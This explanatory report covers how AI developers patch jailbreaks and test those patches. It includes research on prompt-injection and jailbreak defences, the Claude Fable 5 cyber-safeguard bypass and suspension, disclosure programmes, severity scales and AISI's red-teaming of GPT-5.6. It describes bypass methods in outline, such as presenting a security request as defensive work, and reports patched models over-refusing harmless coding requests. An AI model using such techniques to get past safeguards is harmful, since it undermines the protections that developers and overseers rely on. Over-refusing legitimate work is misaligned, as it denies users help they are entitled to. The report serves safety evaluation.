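*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) gives less clear evidence for the same conclusion. The researchers compared a model trained on about 63,000 examples from one collection of jailbreaks with a model trained on a fuller set of 80,000, which included three more types of attack. The second model did better against two attack methods that weren't in either set. But it was also trained on about a quarter more data, and one of the methods is closely related to a type of attack in the fuller set.

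More attacks don't help much if they are nearly all alike. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how this can happen in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. The agent should ignore the hidden instructions and carry on with the user's task rather than refuse it, but the problem of recognising unfamiliar attacks is similar to the one with jailbreaks.

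One experiment started with a set of fixed attack templates and added attacks that a reinforcement-learning attacker had written against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. The attacker was rewarded for any attack that worked, which gave it little incentive to keep exploring, and its attacks clustered around two templates. After Qwen3-4B was trained on the enlarged set, the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

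He and colleagues describe this as a failure to generalise, but their averages are more favourable. The success rate across the unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%. An attacker that searched for new prompts against the trained model succeeded 40.0% of the time, down from 57.5%. The training therefore helped overall but may have made one attack slightly more likely to succeed, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss. With no attack present, the model also completed far fewer of its tasks after training, 49.5% compared with 61.9% before.

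The researchers then gave the attacker an additional reward for strategies that its earlier attacks didn't explain. For each of five phases, they trained a fresh defender on that phase's attacks and tested it on another unseen attack family. With the additional reward, that family's success rate fell from 50% in the first phase to 20% in the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. These trends suggest that rewarding variety helps, but the run with the reward started at a much higher rate and ended only five points below the other.

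Google also warns, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), that a model trained on hand-written attacks that worked against earlier versions may still fail on unseen attacks, even in the same scenario. Hand-written attacks cover too little, so Google trained Gemini on a much broader set of generated attacks.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) looks for the shared mechanism inside the model. Its method simulates the patterns of internal activity that jailbreaks produce and trains the model to stay safe when they occur, without training on written jailbreaks. In Llama-3-8B, when the method searched for the most harmful patterns, the simulated patterns soon covered much of the range that real jailbreaks produce, for every family of attack tested, and the model became safer as coverage grew. Without the search, the simulated patterns stayed within a narrow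 range and safety improved slowly.

This would make sense if jailbreaks that look different as text have similar effects inside the model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the range of patterns and the model's safety both increased over the same training run, and the search may have helped in some other way.

### A success rate of zero

The lightweight patch described earlier appears to do much better than all of these. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) reported a jailbreak success rate of 0% for it. The patch consists of 50 artificial word fragments, each a list of learned numbers, which the system places in front of every prompt. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the patch takes up less than 5 megabytes, while the model itself takes up about 13 gigabytes.

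The researchers first trained the patch to imitate a safer model's refusals. They then trained it on pairs of answers to make the patched model favour the safer model's refusal over the vulnerable model's harmful answer. On 320 harmful requests without a jailbreak, the success rate fell from 68–70% to zero on versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama. In tests on 100 sampled requests, the three jailbreak methods mentioned earlier also failed every time on all three patched models.

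Since the patch wasn't trained on these methods, this is a real test on unseen techniques. How demanding it was depends on whether the attacks could adapt to the patch:

- In the step-by-step refinement attack, an attacker model revised its prompt in response to the answers, but it had only five queries per request.
- The second method adds odd strings to the request, in what the paper calls a simplified form. The paper doesn't state whether the researchers searched for new strings on the patched model or reused old ones.
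- The third method uses fixed jailbreak templates, which don't change in response to anything.

Only the refinement attack clearly adapted to the patched model. If its 100 requests count as independent trials, zero successes implies a 95% upper bound of about 3% on its average success rate with five queries. An attacker with 50 queries or a better search method could exceed that rate.

An experiment by He and colleagues gives some idea of how much adaptation can matter for prompt injection. The researchers recorded the most successful attack on each of several defences for Qwen3-4B. Their average success rate was 21.7% when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when the attacker could revise them. These rates aren't directly comparable, and some of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected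 as vulnerable.

The vulnerable models may also have been easier to patch than a model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests except a few clever jailbreaks. Arif and colleagues had trained them to follow instructions without safety examples, so the models complied with most plain harmful requests.

A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't test whether this patch causes over-refusal. They measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a reference model. For each of the three models, the patched version and the safer model it imitated had the same perplexity to four decimal places. That would happen if both gave the same stock refusals. A patched model that also gave those refusals to harmless requests would still have received a perfect score of zero, so the result can't show whether the model learned to recognise forbidden goals.

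In the same paper, later patches undid most of the benefit of an earlier one. On Llama-2-7B, the researchers patched toxic language first, then gender bias, then compliance with harmful requests. Before any patching, every test prompt drew at least one toxic answer in 25 tries. The first patch reduced this to 43% of prompts, but training the same patch further on the other two problems raised it to 85%. When the researchers instead froze each patch and added the next one beside it, the figure was 93%, although the model now refused all the harmful requests in the final test.

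Toxic language isn't a jailbreak, but the experiment with three problems shows that later patches can largely undo an earlier one. A pinned regression test for the first problem would detect this. The damage was smaller when the researchers trained the same patch on only the first two problems. In that case the figure rose from 43% to 58%, whether or not they mixed old examples into the new training.

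### Harmless requests near the patch

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) measures the side effects of patches much more closely. Its patches use activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it produces an answer and leaves its weights alone. Earlier research had found a direction in that activity, a particular pattern of numbers, that is associated with refusing. Strengthening this pattern makes refusals more likely, including refusals of harmless requests.

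The researchers wanted to test repairs on real failures, since a prompt that a model already refuses doesn't need a patch. They gave eight open-weight models 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak datasets, then used automated grading, ranking and a manual review to select 50 clearly harmful answers per model.

They then generated 29 related prompts for each failure. Nineteen were harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and spelling changes. Five kept the structure of the original but asked for something harmless, and five used the original's most alarming words in a harmless question. A precise patch would refuse the harmful prompts and answer the other ten.

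They tested four steering methods on four of the models. AST pushes the model toward refusal on every prompt. CAST does so only when the model's internal activity meets a condition. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push according to how harmful the prompt appears, and AlphaSteer learns limits intended to protect ordinary use. In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless neighbours not refused.

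| Method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

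All the methods generalised to many of the variants, though the unpatched models already refused some of these. Their effect on harmless prompts varied a great deal. On Gemma, AST and AdaSteer refused almost the same share of harmful prompts, so a developer who replayed only jailbreaks would have seen almost no difference between them. But the model answered only 28.4% of the harmless neighbours with AST, against 86.7% with AdaSteer.

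A general test of ability can also miss the damage. With CAST, Llama's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, fell by just 0.07 percentage points, while its score on the harmless neighbours fell by 26.3 points, or roughly 130 more refusals among 500 prompts. AdaSteer, by contrast, had little effect on Mistral's score on the harmless neighbours but reduced its MMLU score by almost 12 points.

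On Llama, AlphaSteer caused few extra refusals of harmless prompts with alarming words but many of harmless prompts with the same structure as the original. CAST caused more extra refusals of same-structure prompts than of alarming-word prompts on Llama, and the reverse on Gemma. Both patterns support the surface-form explanation for at least part of the effect, since these prompts kept the structure or words of a harmful request but not its purpose.

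These percentages are for steering and may not carry over to a retrained classifier. *PatchBench* also tests a narrow kind of generalisation. Its harmful variants mostly reword, translate or misspell the original request, so a method with a high score could still fail against a new jailbreak technique.

### Teaching the forbidden goal

Some methods try to make the model focus on what a request asks for rather than how it looks. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* trains a model to draft an answer privately and check it for harm before deciding whether to give it. Even with training jailbreaks from a single collection, this method did better against several attacks than ordinary training on more examples from that collection. This may be because the draft is easier to judge than the prompt, since working malware looks much the same however the request was disguised.

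Checking the purpose of an action also worked well against prompt injection. He et al. trained their agent to write out, before each action, whether the action followed from the user's task. This reduced the success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2% and the searching attacker's from 40.0% to 27.5%. The agent also completed more of its ordinary tasks than with attack training alone, though still fewer than before any training. An agent facing prompt injection can compare its actions with a trustworthy task, but a model facing a jailbreak has to judge the goal without one, because the request itself comes from the attacker.

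*Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks. It trains a model on the same intent in several disguises, called wrappers, so that the model learns to respond to the intent. The researchers tested the model on 15 families of attack that they had not used as wrappers in training. They also tested it on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words.

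The training seems to have made both models more cautious in general as well as better at recognising harm. With one set of training data, the Qwen model refused 96.5% of unsafe XSTest prompts, up from 88.5%, but it also refused 20.9% of safe prompts, up from 10.7%. Mistral's refusals of safe prompts rose from 13.3% to 24.1%. If the training had only improved the models' grasp of intent, refusals of unsafe prompts should have risen without more refusals of safe ones.

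Llama did better with a second set of training data. It refused 98.0% of unsafe prompts, up from 95.7%, while its refusals of safe prompts stayed at 14.4%. This kind of training therefore doesn't always increase over-refusal. But the same dataset more than doubled refusals of safe prompts on both Qwen and Mistral, so a developer can't assume that a method that was precise on one model will be precise on another.

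## The patch to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic had to patch Claude Fable 5 within weeks of its launch, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards and the US government responded with export controls. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Unlike the patches in the experiments above, this one went into a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Anthropic gave far less detail about how it tested it.

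### The suspension

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The model was better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so Anthropic gave Fable 5 the strongest safeguards it had ever applied.

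Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and internal teams red-teamed the model for thousands of hours in total before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic describes as a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities", without giving a numerical threshold.

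The Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding in a phone call with the White House, according to Fortune (2026). On the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. US export rules treat giving a noncitizen access to a technology as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

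Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. The company said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. *Fable 5 is back*, a blog post by the security company Immersive Labs, reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said Anthropic had been warned and had chosen not to patch or withdraw the model. Both accounts could be accurate if the warning was verbal and vague. But by the evening of June 12, Anthropic had read a written report that it believed was the basis for the order.

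Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

### The safety margin

Many cybersecurity tasks are useful to both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic doesn't try to block them all. In a post published after the relaunch, Anthropic lists four categories of request that its classifiers are meant to tell apart:

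| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
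| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs | Allow, though some get blocked by mistake |

The safety margin consists of the low-risk and benign requests that the classifiers block anyway. Suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100, and dangerous requests nearly always score above 70 when someone asks plainly. If the developer blocks everything above 70, a disguise that lowers the score by 5 points will get some dangerous requests through. If the developer blocks everything above 45, the same disguise only helps requests that would have scored between 45 and 50, which are probably harmless. A dangerous request that would have scored above 70 now needs a disguise that lowers its score by more than 25 points.

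A wider margin hinders any technique that makes a request look somewhat safer, even one that nobody has reported, so the developer doesn't need to know how the request is disguised. The margin does much less against a technique that hides the danger completely. If an attacker encodes a request so that the classifier can't read it, the request might score 5, and no practical margin would stop it.

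The margin also affects what an attacker gains from a partial success, because the easiest requests to sneak through are those just above the cutoff, which are the least harmful. Anthropic therefore distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones, which reach only the margin or sometimes ambiguous requests; narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour; and universal ones. On June 30 it classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor.

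In the example, this protection also blocks every harmless request from legitimate users that scores between 45 and 70. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than at any earlier launch. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes an open letter from security practitioners who said the model's refusals of basic defensive tasks became a joke in their field on launch day.

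### A minor jailbreak or ordinary defensive work

Anthropic bases its case that the Amazon bypass was minor on comparisons with other models. The company found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration exploit. If so, whatever an attacker gained from Fable 5 was already easy to get elsewhere.

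The exploit is the weakest part of this case. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and it first disclosed the exploit code in its June 30 account. Anthropic classifies writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block, so by that classification at least one answer went beyond the safety margin. Anthropic can still call the bypass minor because weaker models could write the same code, but that argument addresses the harm done, not whether the safeguard worked.

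Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and now runs Luta Security, doesn't think there was a bypass. Anthropic had sent her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives an account of the report. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but cooperated when the researchers presented the task as ordinary defensive work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

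A script that checks whether a flaw has been fixed usually has to trigger the flaw, so the same few lines can also demonstrate the exploit. This may be why Anthropic and Moussouris describe the output so differently. Moussouris argues that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. She says the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse at defence.

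Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to lift the controls. Their request shows how much defenders value these models, but it adds little evidence about this bypass. Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

Neither she nor Anthropic fully answers whether the technique would have made Fable 5 find a flaw that no other model could. The researchers tested Fable 5 on known and planted flaws, most of which were probably easy to find. Such a test can show that the safeguard let a request through, but it can't answer this question. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models, but the comparisons it describes cover only the vulnerabilities in the report. Someone would have to try the technique on much harder code to find out.

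The dispute also matters for regression testing because each stored prompt needs an expected result. Anthropic would save the Amazon prompt as a jailbreak, and the test would pass if the system blocked it. If Moussouris is right, the same prompt belongs with the harmless requests, and the test should pass only if the system answers.

### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the specific technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It adds that in a very small fraction of cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

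Anthropic's post doesn't define a case, which could be a repeat of the original prompts, a reworded version, or the same approach applied to different code. The post also doesn't give the number of cases. By the earlier arithmetic, about 300 attempts without a failure would support a claim of over 99%, and a single failure would raise the number needed to about 470.

The exact percentage matters to an attacker who can retry. CyberScoop reported the figure as 99.9%, while Anthropic's post gave it as "over 99%". A success rate of 0.1% gives an attacker about a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries, compared with the 63% calculated earlier for a rate of 1%. The content that gets through also matters, and Anthropic's description suggests that it would be of little use.

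More importantly, the figure covers only the technique that Anthropic built the patch to stop. It doesn't measure whether the patch would stop the same request if someone hid it in a translation, spread it over twenty messages or put it in an uploaded file. The experiments with retrained guards give some reason to expect protection against close variants, but less against a different technique. The success rate of held-out attacks before and after the patch would have been more informative.

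There is no figure for the side effects either. Anthropic says only that the classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. One would expect false positives there, because the Amazon researchers had made their request look like normal defensive work, so the harmless requests most similar to it are ones programmers make every day. Moussouris seems to have been wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, at least in the form reported, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful to defenders. It is hard to judge whether the patch was worthwhile without the false-positive rates from before and after it.

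When a request to Fable 5 is stopped, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes it over. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If it answers the redirected request as it did in those tests, the user may end up with the same result as before the patch. That is consistent with Anthropic's aim of withholding only what Fable 5 can do and weaker models can't. But a test that counts a case as blocked whenever Fable 5 doesn't answer would not measure whether the user got the help.

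Outside testing offers some reassurance. According to Anthropic, researchers from the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applies this verdict to the new safeguards, but in Anthropic's wording it covers both versions, including the old one that the Amazon technique had got past. The verdict therefore can't show how much the patch improved the safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say which techniques CAISI tried or how many attempts it made.

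CAISI's testers have a record of finding weaknesses, so a favourable verdict from them is stronger evidence than one from testers who have never found any. Anthropic had earlier reported that CAISI and its British counterpart tested several versions of the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found a range of vulnerabilities, both before and after release. Those were different models, so the results provide little evidence of how often the same testers would succeed against a flawed version of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

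Later tests have not settled how well the safeguards resist other techniques. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in its testing. CyberScoop had reported that a second researcher, separate from Amazon, claimed to have jailbroken the model within days of its launch.

Evidence about the newer Fable 5.2 is even thinner. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI safety risks that includes this model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's finding that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The article doesn't tie that finding to any particular model, so it is a reason to test Fable 5.2 with persistent attacks but not evidence that anyone has broken it. Anthropic's figure of over 99% doesn't apply to Fable 5.2 unless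 someone reruns the Amazon technique on it.

### How a report reaches the developer

Amazon's researchers worked for a company whose chief executive could call the White House. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that someone who finds a jailbreak alone has fewer options. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they know the problems well but would also benefit from better terms for testers.

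They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google suggests using the feedback tools in its products, which give a researcher no room to explain a method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

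Even the two companies with reporting routes restrict who can use them and what they can disclose. Both run bug bounties that pay researchers for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. If a technique also works on another company's model, the researcher may not be free to warn that company.

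Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it lets attackers use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and want agreements to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. But they also want agreements to let researchers notify governments and other affected developers at any time, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

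The channel Anthropic opened after the suspension for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already comes close to this. Anyone can submit a report through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. But the programme doesn't pay, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic itself has warned that researchers may sell jailbreaks on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid place to report them.

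They think that outside pressure explains why the cyber channel is so much more open than the one for weapons. If they are right, this could affect regression tests considerably, because a developer can only write tests for jailbreaks it knows about. A suite built from outside reports will have many tests where reporting is easy and few where it is difficult. It might contain 80 cyber jailbreaks and 5 biological ones even if the biology safeguards were weaker.

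Google has given a different reason for not running a disclosure programme, which is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The patching experiments support this reply when the new jailbreaks are variants of a reported technique. Google's argument is stronger for a model that keeps failing against new kinds of attack, but it is hardly a reason to refuse reports.

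In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports all year, grade them by a common standard and notify all affected developers at once. Each developer would have a limited time to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. The CERT Coordination Center, based at the Software Engineering Institute, has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. University researchers took a first step in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT process. If developers cooperated, they could all add a test for the same jailbreak, and outsiders could see how long each fix took.

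### Which jailbreaks get a patch

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a severity scale, which could help developers decide which reports to deal with first. According to Fortune (2026), the plan included a common scoring system and a shared response playbook.

Anthropic published an early draft in July under the name Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of its own framework. It kept four axes much like Anthropic's but renamed three of them, as a comparison with Kumari's summary shows:

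| Question | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How wide is the range of things it unlocks? | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| How easily can someone put it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can someone else find or obtain it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |

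Capability gain depends on how useful the answers are to people who know about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models it takes to get those answers. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can use, but that produces work useful to a professional hacker, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

In Anthropic's draft, the assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest level, CJS-0, which is informational. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, up to CJS-4 for the most critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

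The assessor can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They may raise it if a single answer is dangerous in itself, such as one that reveals a new and critical flaw in widely used software. They may also raise it if no fix will be available soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another that is still open.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, compares the Forum's version to CVSS, the standard system for rating flaws in ordinary software. The Forum's version scores each axis from 0 to 3 and separates severity from likelihood. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on the rating. The ceiling should prevent a famous, easy-to-use jailbreak from getting a high rating if it gives attackers almost nothing new. The Forum doesn't yet want anyone to rely on the ratings and is taking comments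 until December 21.

Both versions measure capability gain against the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak's rating can change over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would score zero.

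Other scales would rank jailbreaks in a different order. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score out of 10 with this formula:

10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it can be adapted to + 0.3 × average quality of the answers)

A technique that worked perfectly on every model and subject would score 10 on 0DIN's scale, even if it only produced information that anyone could find in a library. If it produced only that kind of information, it would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. 0DIN's score is more useful for finding weaknesses that many systems share, and Anthropic's for deciding which weakness could do the most harm today.

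By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass provided about zero capability gain, which would make it CJS-0. Yet Anthropic trained a new classifier for it in less than three weeks and accepted more false positives, probably because the government had switched off the product and a severity score couldn't change that. A shared scale might prevent a repeat if officials and developers agreed on the score. But developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate the severity because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation.

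Anthropic promises to start work immediately on the most severe class of jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It gives no deadlines for the rest. A jailbreak with a low score may therefore go unpatched for a long time, and if the developer only adds regression tests after patching, there will be no test for it during that time either.

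Storing only the high-scoring jailbreaks could be a mistake, because a jailbreak that elicits only trivial help from one model may elicit something dangerous from a more capable successor. The developer could also store the low-scoring ones and replay them on each new model. Checking only whether they work would reveal little, since they remain unpatched. Someone would have to read the answers and score the capability gain again.

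## Repeated attack and repair of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI has patched many jailbreaks that testers found in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and its own tests suggest that the patches generally stopped those jailbreaks. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found new universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before launch. Because AISI attacked the system again after each set of patches, its tests are better evidence than the Fable 5 episode of whether patching makes the next jailbreak harder to find.

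### An unverified patch for GPT-5.5

In April 2026, OpenAI reported on an AISI test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. After six hours of work, AISI's experts had a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including in long exchanges where the model used tools.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguard stack, but AISI couldn't check whether they worked because the version it received had a configuration issue. AISI's report gives the same sequence of events, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI doesn't explain the issue. Its wording places the fault in the version it gave to AISI, while The Decoder places it in the deployed version, which would be more serious because it would also have affected ordinary users.

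A misconfigured test version can make a patch look better or worse than it is. If the test version lacked an updated classifier, the old jailbreak would still work and AISI would wrongly conclude that the patch had failed. If it blocked more than the public version, the jailbreak would fail even if the patch were weak. Testers therefore need to use the configuration that users get.

OpenAI tested the final launch version and reports that it blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. Those campaigns were separate from AISI's test, so the result doesn't cover AISI's jailbreak.

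Before a retest, the developer and the tester could agree on a few prompts that the updated system should block and a few that it should answer. The tester would run these prompts at the start of the retest and again after launch from an ordinary customer account. They would probably reveal a missing classifier immediately, but might not reveal a slightly different blocking threshold.

### OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6

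For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a three-step cycle for handling reported jailbreaks. Staff first reproduce the jailbreak, which confirms that it works and gives them a prompt to test with. They then mitigate it by changing some layer of the safeguard stack, and finally they test the jailbreak again. This retest could become the first run of a pinned regression test.

Besides relying on reports, OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks automatically. The search used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, or about what 1,000 A100 chips would do in 29 days. It combined optimisation, reinforcement learning and methods that use extra computation during an attack to try more options.

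To measure how good a jailbreak was, OpenAI used it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can each take hundreds of tool calls. An attack counted as successful only if the model solved the task and got past all the safeguards along the way. These are the results for the best universal jailbreak that the search found:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
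| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, before the patches | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards on, after the patches | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, unlike some jailbreaks, which confuse a model so much that its answers become useless. The drop from 83.0% to 10.0% must therefore come from the blocking, which was already stopping most attempts before OpenAI added the patches.

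The final 0% is a strong result for long tasks, but the jailbreak could still sometimes produce a forbidden answer. Suppose a task takes 200 tool calls, the safeguards have the same independent chance of blocking each one, and a single block ends the task. Blocking 1% of calls would cut the success rate from 83% to about 11%. Blocking 5% would cut it to about 0.003%, which would almost certainly appear as 0% in any test of a realistic size, even though 95% of individual calls got through.

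This matters more when one or two answers would do harm on their own than it does for OpenAI's main worry, an attacker who needs the model's help through a long operation such as breaking into a bank or an industrial control system.

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on June 3, 2026. They had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches and used both human experts and automated methods. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before the launch on July 9. It doesn't give the number of findings or how long each one took to find, so it isn't clear whether the teams were finding fewer jailbreaks by the end.

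Some of the improvement may have come from stricter blocking in general. In July, OpenAI said its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models. The summary in the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published two weeks earlier for a limited release, didn't include this statement. OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards in between, or may only have added the figure.

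Stricter blocking of this kind could stop unreported jailbreaks, much as Anthropic's safety margin could, but it also stops more legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges this drawback and lets users of ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

### AISI's rounds of testing

AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the system in response, and AISI attacked it again. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours. Some of them stayed effective throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

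These jailbreaks also appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public benchmarks of offensive hacking. In a separate AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The simulated network was simpler than a real company's and had no active defences. Digital Watch notes that AISI, in its report on GPT-5.5, cautioned that such results don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from the model. Safeguards are one reason for that difference, and a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact removes much of that difference.

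By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported. AISI still expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. It had good reason to, since by the end of 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025).

### Why the results are compatible

OpenAI reduced the success rate of its best attack to 0% and fixed everything the private teams found, yet AISI kept breaking the same model. These results are consistent because OpenAI's cover jailbreaks it already knew of and had patched, while AISI was testing whether skilled attackers could find another one.

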